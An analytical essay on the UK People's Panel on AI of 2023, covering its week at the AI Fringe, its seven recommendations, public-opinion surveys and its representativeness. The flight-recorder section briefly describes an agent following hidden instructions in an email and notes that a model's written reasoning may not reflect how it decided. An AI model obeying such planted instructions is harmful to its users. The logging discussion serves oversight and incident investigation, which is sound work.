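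In fifteen minutes with one researcher, a panel member can keep asking until the answer makes sense, which is harder in an hour-long auditorium talk. Members also heard different things in these conversations, so part of the facilitators' job was to get them to pool what they had learned.

At the Fringe that day, the panel attended sessions that touched on the creative industries and one on giving the public a lasting role in decisions about AI. During questions at that session, members asked whether the whole discussion should start with what is good for society instead of with the technology. In the evening they split into small groups to work out which questions such a discussion would begin with. These included how people want to work and travel, how to deal with climate change, and whether "we need school and education".

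Thursday morning's Fringe session was about AI and the future of work. The programme in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) included Smith again, along with Gilbert, Neff, a data ethics specialist from Lloyds Banking Group and an official from the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Wilson Wong of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, said people and companies were asking themselves "Is all of this up to me?", according to an account from the centre.

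The members then walked to Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre. There they watched recordings of the previous day's closing plenary, in which the summit's working groups had reported their conclusions. They also considered the Bletchley Declaration, which had come out on Wednesday.

This was as close as the panel got to Bletchley. Its members could not question anyone there during the proceedings and saw only what the government chose to broadcast or publish. They could attend the Fringe in person and ask questions, so they were much better placed to review it than the summit.

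Two people the panel met on Thursday helped narrow that gap. Arthur, from the ministry that ran the summit, joined the other three experts to discuss with the panel what government, industry, universities and civil society should each do. Schaake, who spoke in the afternoon session on democracy, had chaired the summit's roundtable on risks to society the day before. According to Connected by Data, she had used the summit to highlight calls for AI advisory bodies to include randomly selected citizens.

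The facilitators finished the day by asking members to write a "postcard from the future" describing the world in 2028 if AI had gone well. Members wrote about individual tuition, progress in cancer research, better crop yields, more independence for people with limited mobility and less time in front of screens. The exercise shifted members from reacting to speakers to saying what they wanted, as they would need to do the next morning.

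The organisers estimate that the members had discussed AI for about six hours by this stage. Macaulay counts four deliberation sessions over the week, nearly all in different places because a venue realised at the last minute that it could not host the panel alongside another group. Some members liked the change of scene and the walks in between.

### From discussion to recommendations

The panel had one morning to turn all this into a public statement. On Friday its members reviewed how well the Fringe and the summit had represented the public's concerns, and agreed on seven recommendations. For the review they made one list of what they had been glad to hear and another of what they had wanted to hear more about.

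The members could draw on Wednesday's questions, Thursday's postcards, the discussion of who should do what, and the flip-charts on which facilitators had recorded their comments throughout. But the bulletins contain little about how the members got from these notes to seven agreed points. Davies mentions no vote and does not say who settled the wording. Connected by Data, which edited the panel's chapter in the AI Fringe report, acknowledged there that the members did not all agree on everything. The recommendations are therefore best read as a position the group was willing to present together, and we cannot tell how strongly each member supported each point.

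At half past one the members spent about 15 minutes presenting their conclusions at Friends House, a Quaker building near the British Library, to an audience in the room and on Zoom. People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google were among those who responded, and Davies asked everyone present whether they would commit to championing any of the recommendations.

Hopkins Van Mil then typed up the flip-charts and transcribed the sessions to produce a longer account of the thinking behind the recommendations. It was ready two weeks later, as Davies (2023) announced in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*.

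### What it was like to take part

Margaret gives the fullest account by a member in *Speech at AI UK Conference by member of People's Panel on AI*, based on notes she wrote a few days after she got home. She worked in a busy tearoom, where her main concern was keeping customers happy "with a full English, coffee and cakes". She doubted that she could still absorb new information, and at first found terms such as machine learning and generative AI overwhelming. Most of the others seemed to feel much the same, "nervous but excited".

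She credits the change partly to the timetable, which mixed workshops and discussions with the Fringe events, and partly to the staff, who persuaded the members that nobody would think a comment silly. The members were soon talking so heatedly that the facilitators, Henrietta and Jamie, had trouble writing it all down. Margaret had never expected to have coherent opinions on such a technical subject. She remembered feeling powerful, and thrilled to be standing in the British Library among academics and politicians.

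She gave this speech as a representative of the panel, and people who volunteer to do that are probably the ones who enjoyed the panel most. But most of the members agreed to stay involved after the week ended, so she was not the only enthusiastic one.

Janet, another member, remembered the week as exhausting. She said at the discussion that Connected by Data wrote up that the group never stopped talking about AI, and that people woke at three in the morning to note down questions for the next day. In one session, somebody suggested to them that ordinary citizens could not understand the technology. Janet expected the panel to keep hearing this, but thought its members could still ask what value a system had and whether society wanted it.

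## What did the panel recommend?

The members presented seven recommendations at Friends House. Shortened from the wording that Davies published afterwards, they were:

1. a global governing body for AI
2. a UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of its decisions
3. awareness raising about AI across society
4. a safe transition, with training, to working alongside AI
5. a continued national conversation about AI, with the panel kept on
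6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. transparency from everyone involved, at all times

Numbers 1, 2 and 5 ask for citizens to be involved, which was also Connected by Data's cause. All seven recommendations set a general direction, without costs or a timetable. They are not ranked by importance, and the panel's chapter in the AI Fringe report describes number 6 as the main challenge for governments. The members seldom said who should act. The chapter assigns most of the work to governments, though companies would clearly have to do much of number 7.

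### A global body and a British system

The global body would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and poorer countries would take part in its work on regulation. The published reasons for it are limited. Members thought both national and global rules were needed, and they considered international involvement one of the values that should underpin AI.

Only governments could set up such a body, but the panel did not specify its powers. It could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can send inspectors into nuclear sites, or the OECD, which mostly publishes standards and relies on its members to follow them. It is also unclear how anyone would choose citizens to speak for the world, or who would count as impartial when many leading experts work for the companies building AI models.

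The members gave a little more detail for Britain. Scientists, ethicists, campaigners and companies would meet in roundtables and supply evidence to the government and to citizens, who would then "work with roundtables on decisions". This could mean that citizens and ministers decide after hearing the experts, or that the experts and companies share in the decisions as partners. Tennison and Davies later restated the recommendation so that government and citizens decide together and everyone else only provides evidence. The AI Fringe chapter is more cautious, asking for citizens to have "meaningful opportunities for influence" on policy, which a minister could grant while still ignoring what they said.

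One member argued that neither the government nor AI experts should settle these matters alone: "They need to come to the middle, and the middle is us". The same person expected citizens to stop some uses of AI and speed up others, such as a medical advance. But the members did not specify which decisions they meant. Hospitals, schools and councils make thousands of choices about AI, so someone would have to pick the few that go to citizens and settle what happens when citizens and ministers disagree.

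### Binding rules and red lines

The members wanted the rules to be binding, whoever made them. They looked to the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act, and asked why the UK was not preparing stronger law of its own. One member asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" They called for regulation and laws "with teeth", according to the AI Fringe chapter, which does not specify the penalties or who would impose them.

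This is firmer than most of what the members presented at Friends House, but it is not in any of the seven recommendations. Someone who read only the recommendations might conclude that the panel mainly wanted to be consulted.

The members also discussed red lines, meaning things that AI should never do. Davies listed them two weeks later:

- increase inequality or division in society
- profile people in ways that undermine equality
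- abuse personal data
- replace human interaction where that is the best option for society
- take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors

The ban on AI judges would be the easiest to write into law, since it is usually clear whether a person or a machine decided a case. A rule on inequality would be much harder to write, because inequality has many causes and a company can't know in advance whether its product will add to it. The recommendation on human interaction applies only where such interaction is best, so people would have to argue about each use. EU legislators had a similar problem and mostly banned particular practices, such as indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases.

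Connected by Data added in the AI Fringe chapter that social media platforms already risk crossing these lines frequently. That may be the organisers' own interpretation, but it fits the members' worries about misinformation and mental health.

### Awareness raising

The third recommendation is for people to learn about AI at school, at home, at work and in their communities. They should hear about risks, such as addiction to social media, as well as opportunities.

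The main argument for this was the members' own experience during the week. Tennison and Davies write that members mostly felt fear at the start and became more hopeful as they learned what current systems cannot do. Davies recorded, for example, that after talking to researchers about medical AI, one member noted that a system learns from existing data and that without any "it can't be better than an existing doctor".

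The organisers were wary of leaving this to publicists. In its summary of the talks before the summit, the government had reported concerns that public scepticism and fear were holding back the adoption of AI. Davies thought officials seemed to favour a communications campaign about the benefits, and objected that people who learn more may trust some technologies more and others less. The panel likewise insisted on covering risks, though a minister could still claim to have raised awareness by paying for advertisements.

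One member wanted education to start young, so that children learn to tell what is real, and realised that teachers would need time and resources. The member asked, "Where is this money going to come from?", but the recommendation does not specify a source of funding.

### The training fund

On work, the members asked for a safe transition that leaves nobody behind. They worried that AI would take some jobs and change others. After the Fringe sessions on the creative industries, they questioned whether quicker scripts and films were worth having if people lost work or room for creativity. One member wanted workers to have an equal opportunity to move into other fields. Another wanted technology to do more for disabled people.

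The panel suggested "a tax pot dedicated to training and reskilling, funded by employer contributions". Connected by Data quotes an attendee who liked this recommendation for being "specific and tangible". It was more specific than the others, but the members did not settle whether every employer would pay or only those that use AI to cut jobs, how much they would pay, or who would run the fund. The fund would presumably cover course fees, but it is unclear whether it would also replace the wages of people who stop work to retrain. For many of them, lost wages would be the larger cost.

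Britain already had a tax of roughly this kind, the apprenticeship levy. According to Loughborough University's *Apprenticeship funding explained*, an employer owes 0.5% of its annual pay bill, minus a £15,000 allowance, so only employers with pay bills above £3 million pay anything. An employer with a £5 million pay bill would owe £25,000 before the allowance and £10,000 after it. The money goes into an account that the employer can spend only on training and assessment. Since August 2026, according to the Department for Education, this has meant apprenticeships, foundation apprenticeships and apprenticeship units.

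The levy would need changes to do what the panel wanted. Employers mostly spend the money on their own staff, so it does little for people who have already lost their jobs. Freelancers, who are common in the creative trades, have no employer to contribute for them. And because the charge depends on the pay bill, a company that replaced half its staff with software would pay less, just when more people needed retraining. A fund for this purpose might have to rely on a different tax, such as one on profits or AI spending, but firms that use AI without cutting jobs would pay that too.

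Tennison and Davies later listed the panel's recommendations but left out the tax pot, the only proposal that came with a source of funding.

### A continued conversation

The members argued for a continued national conversation about AI because the technology changes quickly and citizens already make serious decisions on juries. They wanted the People's Panel to continue as part of that conversation. The AI Fringe chapter names the UK government as responsible for supporting the conversation, but in the meantime only the organisers could keep the panel going. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) mentions monthly meetings on Zoom, with support promised until the end of March.

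The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, term of office or duties for a permanent panel. The comparison with juries is also a poor argument for keeping the same people, because courts draw new jurors for each trial. Eleven people who discussed AI every month would soon know much more about it than their neighbours and be less able to represent them, though they would probably ask better questions. Replacing a few members at a time might be a reasonable compromise. Connected by Data was open to widening the group and invited organisations to commission new reviews that would include more people.

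### A vision of life with AI

The sixth recommendation is the vaguest. The panel members called for "inclusive collaboration" on a vision of life in which AI is used to "enhance and balance human needs", but did not say who would collaborate or how the result would affect any decision.

The idea came from their question at the Fringe about starting from what is good for society. Some felt that people were getting "progress for progress sake". In Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*, Helena Hollis of Connected by Data argued for starting there because anybody can answer a question about the life they want to live, while only certain people can answer one about what AI can do.

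The members had made a start on such a vision the day before, when they wrote their postcard from 2028. On top of the gains in tuition, cancer research, crop yields, mobility and screen time, Connected by Data recorded these hopes:

- **Education:** Good teaching about AI has made the future less frightening.
- **Transport:** Automation has cut costs and given people more choice, including self-driving cars.
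- **Health:** AI helps with routine staff work and prescriptions, and points patients to remedies.
- **Food:** Supplies are secure, and fewer people in the world go hungry.
- **Housing:** Homes are affordable, partly because AI analyses land use and supports better inheritance policies.
- **Online safety:** AI detects harmful content, and people who break the law face serious consequences.
- **Work:** People work "smarter, not harder", and nobody has forgotten those who lost their jobs.

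Much of this depends on politics as well as technology. Software can show where there is room to build, but councils still have to grant permission and someone has to pay for the homes. Funding is a problem for AI projects too. Speakers at the Fringe had complained that a start-up solving the problems of wealthy men could raise money far more easily than one meeting grassroots needs.

Parts of the postcard are also hard to reconcile with the red lines. Individual tuition and automated prescriptions could replace conversations with a teacher or pharmacist that people would rather keep. The members had little time to work through such cases, and in their sixth recommendation they in effect asked for somebody to do so.

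### The flight recorder

The last recommendation is for "stakeholders" to act with transparency at all times, which could apply to anyone from a minister to an app developer. One member wanted "full disclosure on things such as social media algorithms". The panel gave the narrower example of a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect intellectual property but allow open sharing when things go wrong. The AI Fringe chapter describes this as a tamper-proof record that investigators and inquiries could see when it was in the public interest.

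Airliners carry two recorders. The cockpit voice recorder picks up speech, radio calls, alarms and engine noise. The flight data recorder logs measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. New aircraft must log at least 88 of them, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a guide from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. New data overwrites the oldest, so a modern voice recorder keeps the last 2 hours and a data recorder the last 25, according to *Black box flight recorders* from the ATSB, the NTSB's Australian counterpart. The memory has to survive a violent impact and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Australia made recorders compulsory after a 1960 crash in Queensland killed 29 people and the inquiry could not establish the cause.

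The airline does not control who opens the recorders. In the United States, the NTSB takes both to its headquarters, where a committee that includes the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union listens to the voice recording and writes a transcript. The NTSB publishes the relevant parts of the transcript, but the law forbids it to release any of the audio.

British law is also strict. Under *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018), investigators generally need a court order to give protected records to anyone else. The court must find that the benefits outweigh the harm to current and future investigations. A coroner requested cockpit video from a crash that killed eleven people, and in a judgment published by the National Archives, the High Court noted that such recordings have "a very high degree of protection". The public gets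 the investigators' findings but seldom the recording, so real flight recorders are much less open than the one the panel imagined.

Researchers had already proposed similar recorders for machines. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) is a draft standard for one, and *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes a device that would continuously record a system's sensor data, internal state and decisions, along with what its operator did. For AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give a detailed list of what companies should keep:

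- the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests
- web pages and other outside material that the system took in
- any written reasoning it produced before acting
- its answers and actions, including its use of tools
- the exact version of the system, with times and a history of changes

An investigator with this log could see, for example, that an email contained hidden instructions and that the agent followed them. The written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer, so investigators would need to read it with some caution. For a simpler system that scores loan applications, the log could be much shorter, recording only the applicant's data, the software version, the score and what the lender did next.

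A plane crash is usually obvious at once, so 25 hours of data is normally enough. An unfair loan decision may come to light months later, if at all, so a company would have to keep its logs for much longer. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period, which companies would extend for investigations and perhaps for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept records for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Long storage costs money and puts users' privacy at risk. The panel's wording protects companies' intellectual property but not the people whose private messages the logs would contain, even though abuse of personal data was one of the panel's red lines.

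The members also didn't specify who could open the recorder or what counts as things going wrong. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones on request. In serious cases, investigators might also examine the model itself, perhaps at the company's offices to protect its secrets. But outside investigators often depend on a company's voluntary cooperation, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out.

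According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a company's own log is also hard to trust because it is more like a logbook that the crew writes than a flight recorder, which outsiders build, seal and read. The paper proposes adding evidence from secure hardware that the company did not make. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that makes tampering detectable and lets a company disclose some entries while keeping others confidential. An intruder could still cut off the end of the log unnoticed unless somebody held a copy elsewhere, so a tamper-proof log is probably too much to expect.

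The EU has chosen a less public arrangement than the one the panel proposed. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Article 78 requires regulators to protect any trade secrets and source code they obtain. This arrangement is fairly close to aviation practice, and would give the panel the investigations it wanted without the open sharing. The members did not say whether the investigations or the open sharing mattered more to them.

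## What did the panel make of frontier risk and of present harms?

The members' review of the summit and the Fringe, which Davies published on 3 November, is the clearest guide to what they thought of both kinds of risk.

The members were glad to hear about the creative industries, education, jobs, elections and the need for regulation. They also liked hearing about the politics of AI, including that "not everyone thinks this is a good idea". They welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's attention to safety and the comparisons to nuclear power and airlines. Their idea of a flight recorder may have come from those comparisons.

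The table compares the five things they wanted more of with the summit's priorities and with the open letter of 30 October.

| The panel wanted more on | At the summit | In the open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Current harms, particularly through social media | One roundtable on risks to society, limited to frontier AI | The main complaint, though social media was not among the examples |
| Practical safety systems against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction | Misuse was one of the two priority risks | Not mentioned |
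| The power technologists hold, and who should have it | Not a priority, though one speaker raised it on the second day | A central complaint |
| How citizens should be involved | Two roundtables called for it | Asked for a say for affected communities and workers |
| AI and climate | Not a priority | Not among the examples |

The members agreed with the campaigners about the power of technology companies and with the government about weapons, so neither side could fairly claim their full support. Their request for "practical" safety systems suggests that they accepted the danger and wanted to know what anyone would do about it. The summit's main answer, the voluntary agreement on testing new models, was much weaker than the rules for airlines.

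The panel's views on power overlapped somewhat with those of people who study extreme risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, praised the signatories for placing a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of frontier AI, most of which are wealthy technology companies. But the panel went further and asked whether powerful firms should have so much power, a question a government can ignore even while holding them responsible for safety.

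Neither list includes loss of control, the summit's other priority, but this doesn't show that the members dismissed it. The lists cover what they wanted to hear more about, which reflects gaps in the programme rather than the size of each danger, and they may have felt they had heard enough about loss of control. On the first call, they had asked whether AI could get into the wrong hands, which is a question about misuse. They had also asked what happens when people rely on AI every day, which is about a slower and more ordinary loss of control than the one the summit discussed.

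The panel's comments on present harms call for the same caution, because the members were reviewing both events together. The Fringe was meant to cover what the summit left out, so their complaint about social media was partly a complaint about the Fringe. The summit's hosts were still open to criticism. *After the Summit* (2023) points out that for many people the problems with AI are privacy and deceptive content, which the Declaration's signatories called critically important, and that these could reasonably have been part of the summit's core focus.

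Industry contributors, like campaigners, wanted more attention to present harms. In the AI Fringe report, they argued that existential risks, though important, "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence", and urged the government to put people's concerns about present-day AI first, partly because this would help promote adoption. But the panel's request about weapons is a reason to doubt that ordinary people would be content to leave extreme risks to others.

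### From fear to hope?

The record of the week shows a less clear-cut change from fear to hope than Tennison and Davies describe. On the first call, the one-word answers that Davies published already included "intrigued", "informed" and "potential" as well as fearful ones.

By Wednesday evening one member was "still on the fence" but had "different hopes and concerns". Another had decided to learn about AI instead of "hoping it will go away". A third said they had moved "from the middle, to be more hopeful". A facilitator recalled in the AI Fringe report that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears and more confidence that they could challenge AI that was not working in their interests.

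The organisers selected these individual remarks, which do not show how many members changed their minds or by how much. Some of the hope was about taking part in the panel, as with the member who told the organisers that the week "left me with a lot of hope" and went on to say that the process should continue.

The organisers attributed the hope mainly to learning about AI's limits, such as ChatGPT's out-of-date answer about the prime minister, which had surprised many members. Tennison and Davies saw the lesson as being that a chatbot is a model, rather than a live brain, which a company has trained on data it chose and which is expensive to retrain. To members, it became "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield".

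This was a good lesson in how language models work, but a poor basis for predicting what later ones would do. Developers could work around the knowledge cut-off, and it did not make even the 2023 chatbot safe. A model that cannot name the prime minister can still help someone write a convincing fraudulent email. One member had noted that medical AI depends on existing data. That is still a constraint, but it does not set a general limit on what AI can discover. By late 2026, the leading models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and when working as agents they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Methods for aligning and monitoring them were still imperfect.

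Anyone who was hopeful in 2023 because of what ChatGPT could not do would therefore have had reason to reconsider. Tennison and Davies give a second source of hope, having some control over how AI is used. People can keep this hope even as the technology improves, but only if someone gives the public a say.

The UK public has become more familiar with AI but not more hopeful about it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a government survey conducted online with 4,225 UK adults in August 2023, found that 66% could explain at least partly what AI was, up from 56% a year earlier, while the share expecting it to have a negative effect on society rose from 20% to 25%. But people who could explain AI were more likely than others to expect a positive effect, so the growing pessimism may have come from the news rather than from a better understanding of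 AI.

The trend has continued. The Office for National Statistics' *Public opinions and social trends, Great Britain* (2023) found that, in the fortnight of the summit, 47% of adults in Great Britain neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would benefit them. By June 2026 this had fallen to 37%, and the share who disagreed had nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%. That month's survey of 3,510 people (Office for National Statistics, 2026) also found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 26% in November 2023. Most respondents had not spent a week questioning researchers as the panel had, so the figures do not refute the organisers' account. But they suggest that using AI more does not replace the kind of learning the panel did.

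### The harms the members raised

Social media came up on the first evening and was still on the list on the last day. One member wanted a balance "between revenue generation and honesty and transparency". The systems that rank posts, like loan-scoring software, largely fell outside the summit's definition of frontier AI.

The public shares this distrust. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 or over between November 2025 and March 2026, and only 18% trusted social media companies to keep personal data safe, compared with 75% for banks. In the same survey, 88% were very or somewhat concerned about harmful AI-generated content online. That problem is partly newer than the one the panel discussed, because AI now produces some posts as well as ranking them.

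The members' worry about jobs looks typical. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. One in five thought it would create civil unrest, which is hard to classify as either a present harm or a frontier risk. The survey covered 2,000 people in April 2026, and 41% of them agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI" (Simperl, *More fear than hope*, 2026).

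Data was a recurring topic on the panel's first day in London. Davies recorded hopes that companies would store it safely and respect privacy, and a concern that developers spent too little time making datasets fair. Members also learned about model collapse, in which models get worse because they train on text that earlier models produced. By Wednesday they were asking who owns and controls AI, and one remarked that "what could be good in the public sector, could be dangerous in the private". Similarly, about three-quarters of DSIT's respondents were comfortable with public bodies using data to find patterns and trends, but only 54% were comfortable with businesses doing so.

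Views on unfairness are harder to compare because the answers depend heavily on the question. In August 2023, only 14% of people picked biased AI as one of its greatest risks. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about AI that decides who is eligible for benefits such as Universal Credit, 59% were concerned, up from 44% in 2022/23. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* dates the later fieldwork to October and November 2024. A computer wrongly stopping someone's benefits may be easier to imagine than "bias" on a list of risks.

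Members hoped AI would provide individual tuition but feared it would disrupt learning. The public seems just as divided. In the June 2026 survey, people most often expected better access to learning as a benefit for themselves (29%), while 57% of DSIT's respondents were concerned that AI would harm people's ability to think creatively or critically.

The panel stood out most on climate. One member said it "doesn't really feel like we're using AI in the right ways" on climate change, and others found the examples at the Fringe very limited, according to Davies. They wanted to know whether AI's current path was compatible with a stable climate. The academic contributors to the AI Fringe report made a related complaint that most AI developers do not treat environmental sustainability as a direct concern, even though data centres use a lot of energy.

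The wider public was more relaxed. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK Government survey of 4,947 adults in July and August 2024, found that 54% expected AI to have a positive effect on monitoring climate change. Only 17% counted climate and the environment among the country's most important issues. The panel members may have cared more about the environment than most people, or they may just have noticed how little it came up in a week of talks about the future.

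### Which risks worry the public most?

The public worries about both kinds of risk. Some present or near-term harms rank above the extreme risks and others rank well below them.

The best evidence from around the time of the summit is the August 2023 survey, which asked people which of a list of risks were the greatest "from the use of AI in society" and let them choose up to three. The results included:

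- AI displacing jobs, 45%
- a loss of human creativity and problem-solving, 35%
- humans losing control of AI, 34%
- AI being used for cyber-crime and terrorism, 23%
- decisions that humans cannot understand or explain, 23%
- bias and unfair outcomes, 14%

The unions behind the open letter could cite the top answer, job loss, in support of their case. But more than twice as many people chose loss of control as chose bias, which is evidence against the idea that it was mainly technology companies and politicians who worried about extreme risks. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought that heavy coverage of existential risk in the preceding months had probably raised those figures. Job loss also may not count as a present harm here, because many of the people who chose it in 2023 were probably thinking about jobs that AI might take later.

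DSIT's larger survey of 2025–26 points more towards everyday harms. People could choose as many answers as they liked to the question "Which of the following, if any, concerns you about the use of AI?" The most common were inaccurate information (74%), privacy and security (69%), false or misleading information (64%), job losses (63%), deliberately misleading images or videos (62%) and weaker thinking (57%). Concern about jobs rose from 45% to 63%, but this does not show that more people worry about them, because answers were no longer limited to three.

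The questionnaire DSIT used also offered the answer "AI evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled". This was not among the six most common answers, so at most about 57% of respondents chose it, though that could still be a large number of people. The questionnaire had no option about weapons or terrorism, so it cannot show whether the public shares the panel's concern about weapons of mass destruction. The June 2026 survey is even less useful on extreme risks because it asked how AI could harm people's own lives. The top answers were difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of cybercrime (63%).

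People who answer in their own words do not always separate frontier risks from present harms. In YouGov interviews in the UK, a man from the South East worried that criminals could copy a child's voice to trick a parent, then added that he was "also concerned about the potential loss of control".

The signatories of the open letter feared that talk of remote dangers was drawing attention away from present ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk makes people less concerned about current harms. In three online experiments, they showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK different portrayals of AI's risks. Concern about current harms stayed high even among people who had just read dramatic warnings. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term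 risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems.

Worry does not always lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A campaigner might reasonably lead with jobs, but the result does not show that people consider extinction unimportant.

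The experiments address only part of the letter's complaint. A person can worry about fake videos and biological weapons at the same time, but a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, so its hosts had to leave some topics out. The panel wanted the summit to make time for both present harms and frontier risks.

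## How much weight can the verdict of eleven people bear?

Davies called the panel's members "representative members of the public" in his bulletins. The organisers also acknowledged, in the chapter that Connected by Data edited for the AI Fringe report, that "No one group can speak for the entire public". Anyone using the panel's conclusions has to decide how far to treat its members as representative, given that caveat.

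### Eleven is a very small number

Suppose someone had picked 11 people from the population entirely at random. If a minority makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that none of its members is in the group is (1 − *p*)¹¹. This is about 57% for a minority of 5% and about 31% for a minority of 10%. The 10% minority would have at most one member in the group about 70% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the 5% minority, the organisers would have needed 59 people.

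Counting opinions works no better. If 6 of the 11 held some view, the 95% confidence interval for the whole population would run from about 23% to 83%, so the view could belong to a small minority or a large majority. If all 11 held it, the interval would still start at about 72%. These figures also assume that people answer independently, but the panel's members had spent a week influencing one another.

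Stratifying the draw helps with the traits on the organisers' list, and it guaranteed, for example, an even split between men and women. But with 12 places, a group that makes up 5% of the population would be due 0.6 of a place, so it gets either nobody or more than its share. The organisers also couldn't match the population on combinations of traits, because the seven they used would produce 128 combinations even if each had only two categories. The list did not include opinions, so the draw did nothing to ensure a representative number of people who were already keen on AI, or who trusted ministers to deal with it.

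The usual reply is that mini-publics don't try to measure opinion. Connected by Data contrasts surveys, a "low power" method that gives a one-dimensional picture, with deliberation, a "high power" one in which people weigh evidence and reach a judgement. This reply has some merit. When a member asked how anyone could regulate AI without repercussions, the question was a good one even if most people wouldn't have thought of it.

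But calling the result the public's considered judgement implies that most other people would reach similar conclusions after a similar week. Eleven people are as weak a basis for that prediction as they are for a poll. The only real way to check it is to repeat the exercise with different people.

Richard Milne of the Kavli Centre argued that these conversations are about people's lives, on which people are the experts, and hardly about AI. That argument is stronger for social media and jobs than for biological weapons or loss of control, because the panel members had no everyday experience of the last two and depended on what others told them.

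Adding members would not answer the political philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to mini-publics. As Petit and Oleart (2026) explain in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, she regards them as a "shortcut" that requires everyone else to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lot. The People's Panel had no power, so nobody had to defer to it. But the objection does apply to the panel's second recommendation, that citizens help make decisions about AI for the whole country.

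### The opt-in list

The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* recommend that everyone should have an equal opportunity to be selected. The People's Panel did not meet this standard, because the Sortition Foundation wrote only to its opt-in list and nobody else could be selected. The members had in effect volunteered twice, once for the list and once for the panel.

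Writing to random addresses helps less than one might expect. The organisers of the Belgian government's 2024 citizens' panel on AI posted 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies, or about 7%. They sent half of the letters to people in less favourable socioeconomic circumstances, who are less likely to come forward, but 47% of the final panel had still been through higher education, against a target of 41%. Unlike an opt-in list, though, a letter can reach someone who has never considered joining a civic panel.

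Volunteers distort the result only if they differ from other people on the matter under discussion. The organisers addressed the most obvious difference by reserving places for people who knew little about AI. They did not account for volunteers' enthusiasm for public participation, and it is hard to see how they could have with this list.

The Belgian figures suggest that this enthusiasm matters. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) reports in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that the Belgian members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end. When asked whether citizens drawn by lot could develop a vision on complex issues, they gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 at the start and 4.4 at the end. Their trust in politics averaged 2.8 at the start. People who sign up to hear about civic lotteries probably start out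 at least as favourable to them as the Belgian members did. Self-selection is therefore a bigger problem for the People's Panel's requests for a public role than for its views on social media or work.

### Who made the case for frontier risk?

Margaret, the member who worked in a tearoom, told a conference in 2024 that the public can form opinions on anything in their daily lives "if given the relevant information", as Computer Weekly reported. The information the panel received depended on Connected by Data and Hopkins Van Mil, which chose the Fringe sessions members attended, and on the Fringe's organisers, who had already chosen the speakers. Davies invited people to volunteer as expert witnesses, which gave outsiders some chance of being heard. The OECD also recommends that participants hear from experts and advocates they have picked themselves, but the bulletins do not mention any picked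 by the members.

The choice of speakers was lopsided on frontier risk. The bulletins name nobody from a group mainly concerned with extreme risks, and two of the first people the members heard were inclined to play such fears down. In the same week, Nick Clegg of Meta compared worries about AI to a past "moral panic" over video games and even bicycles, and warned against regulating too early, according to Hogg (2023) in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to…*. Neff recorded Nigel Shadbolt telling the Fringe audience that "There is nothing at home in the circuits" of frontier models. Whether a model is conscious has little to do with whether it can help someone make a weapon or will do what its developers intended, but a newcomer could easily have thought the danger depended on consciousness.

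The Fringe included a session on AI safety cultures on the Thursday, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, but Connected by Data does not list it among the sessions the panel attended. People who took extreme risks seriously were not hard to find, since campaigners had arranged a public event on extinction risk just outside Bletchley Park for the eve of the summit, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the keynote speaker. The panel members got the government's case mostly from a recording and the Bletchley Declaration, because their session with a DSIT official was about who should do what.

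The organisers could reply that frontier risk already had its own summit and that the Fringe existed to discuss everything else. This is a fair defence of the Fringe but a weaker one of the panel, whose brief was to give a verdict on AI as a whole and to assess both events.

The imbalance affects how we should read the panel's conclusions. The members asked for practical safety systems against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction even though nobody from a group that specialises in such dangers had come to persuade them, so the request probably reflects genuine concern. Their lists left out loss of control, but this is much weaker evidence of their views, because they had little chance to hear the argument from someone who believed it, let alone challenge it.

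### The convenor's interest

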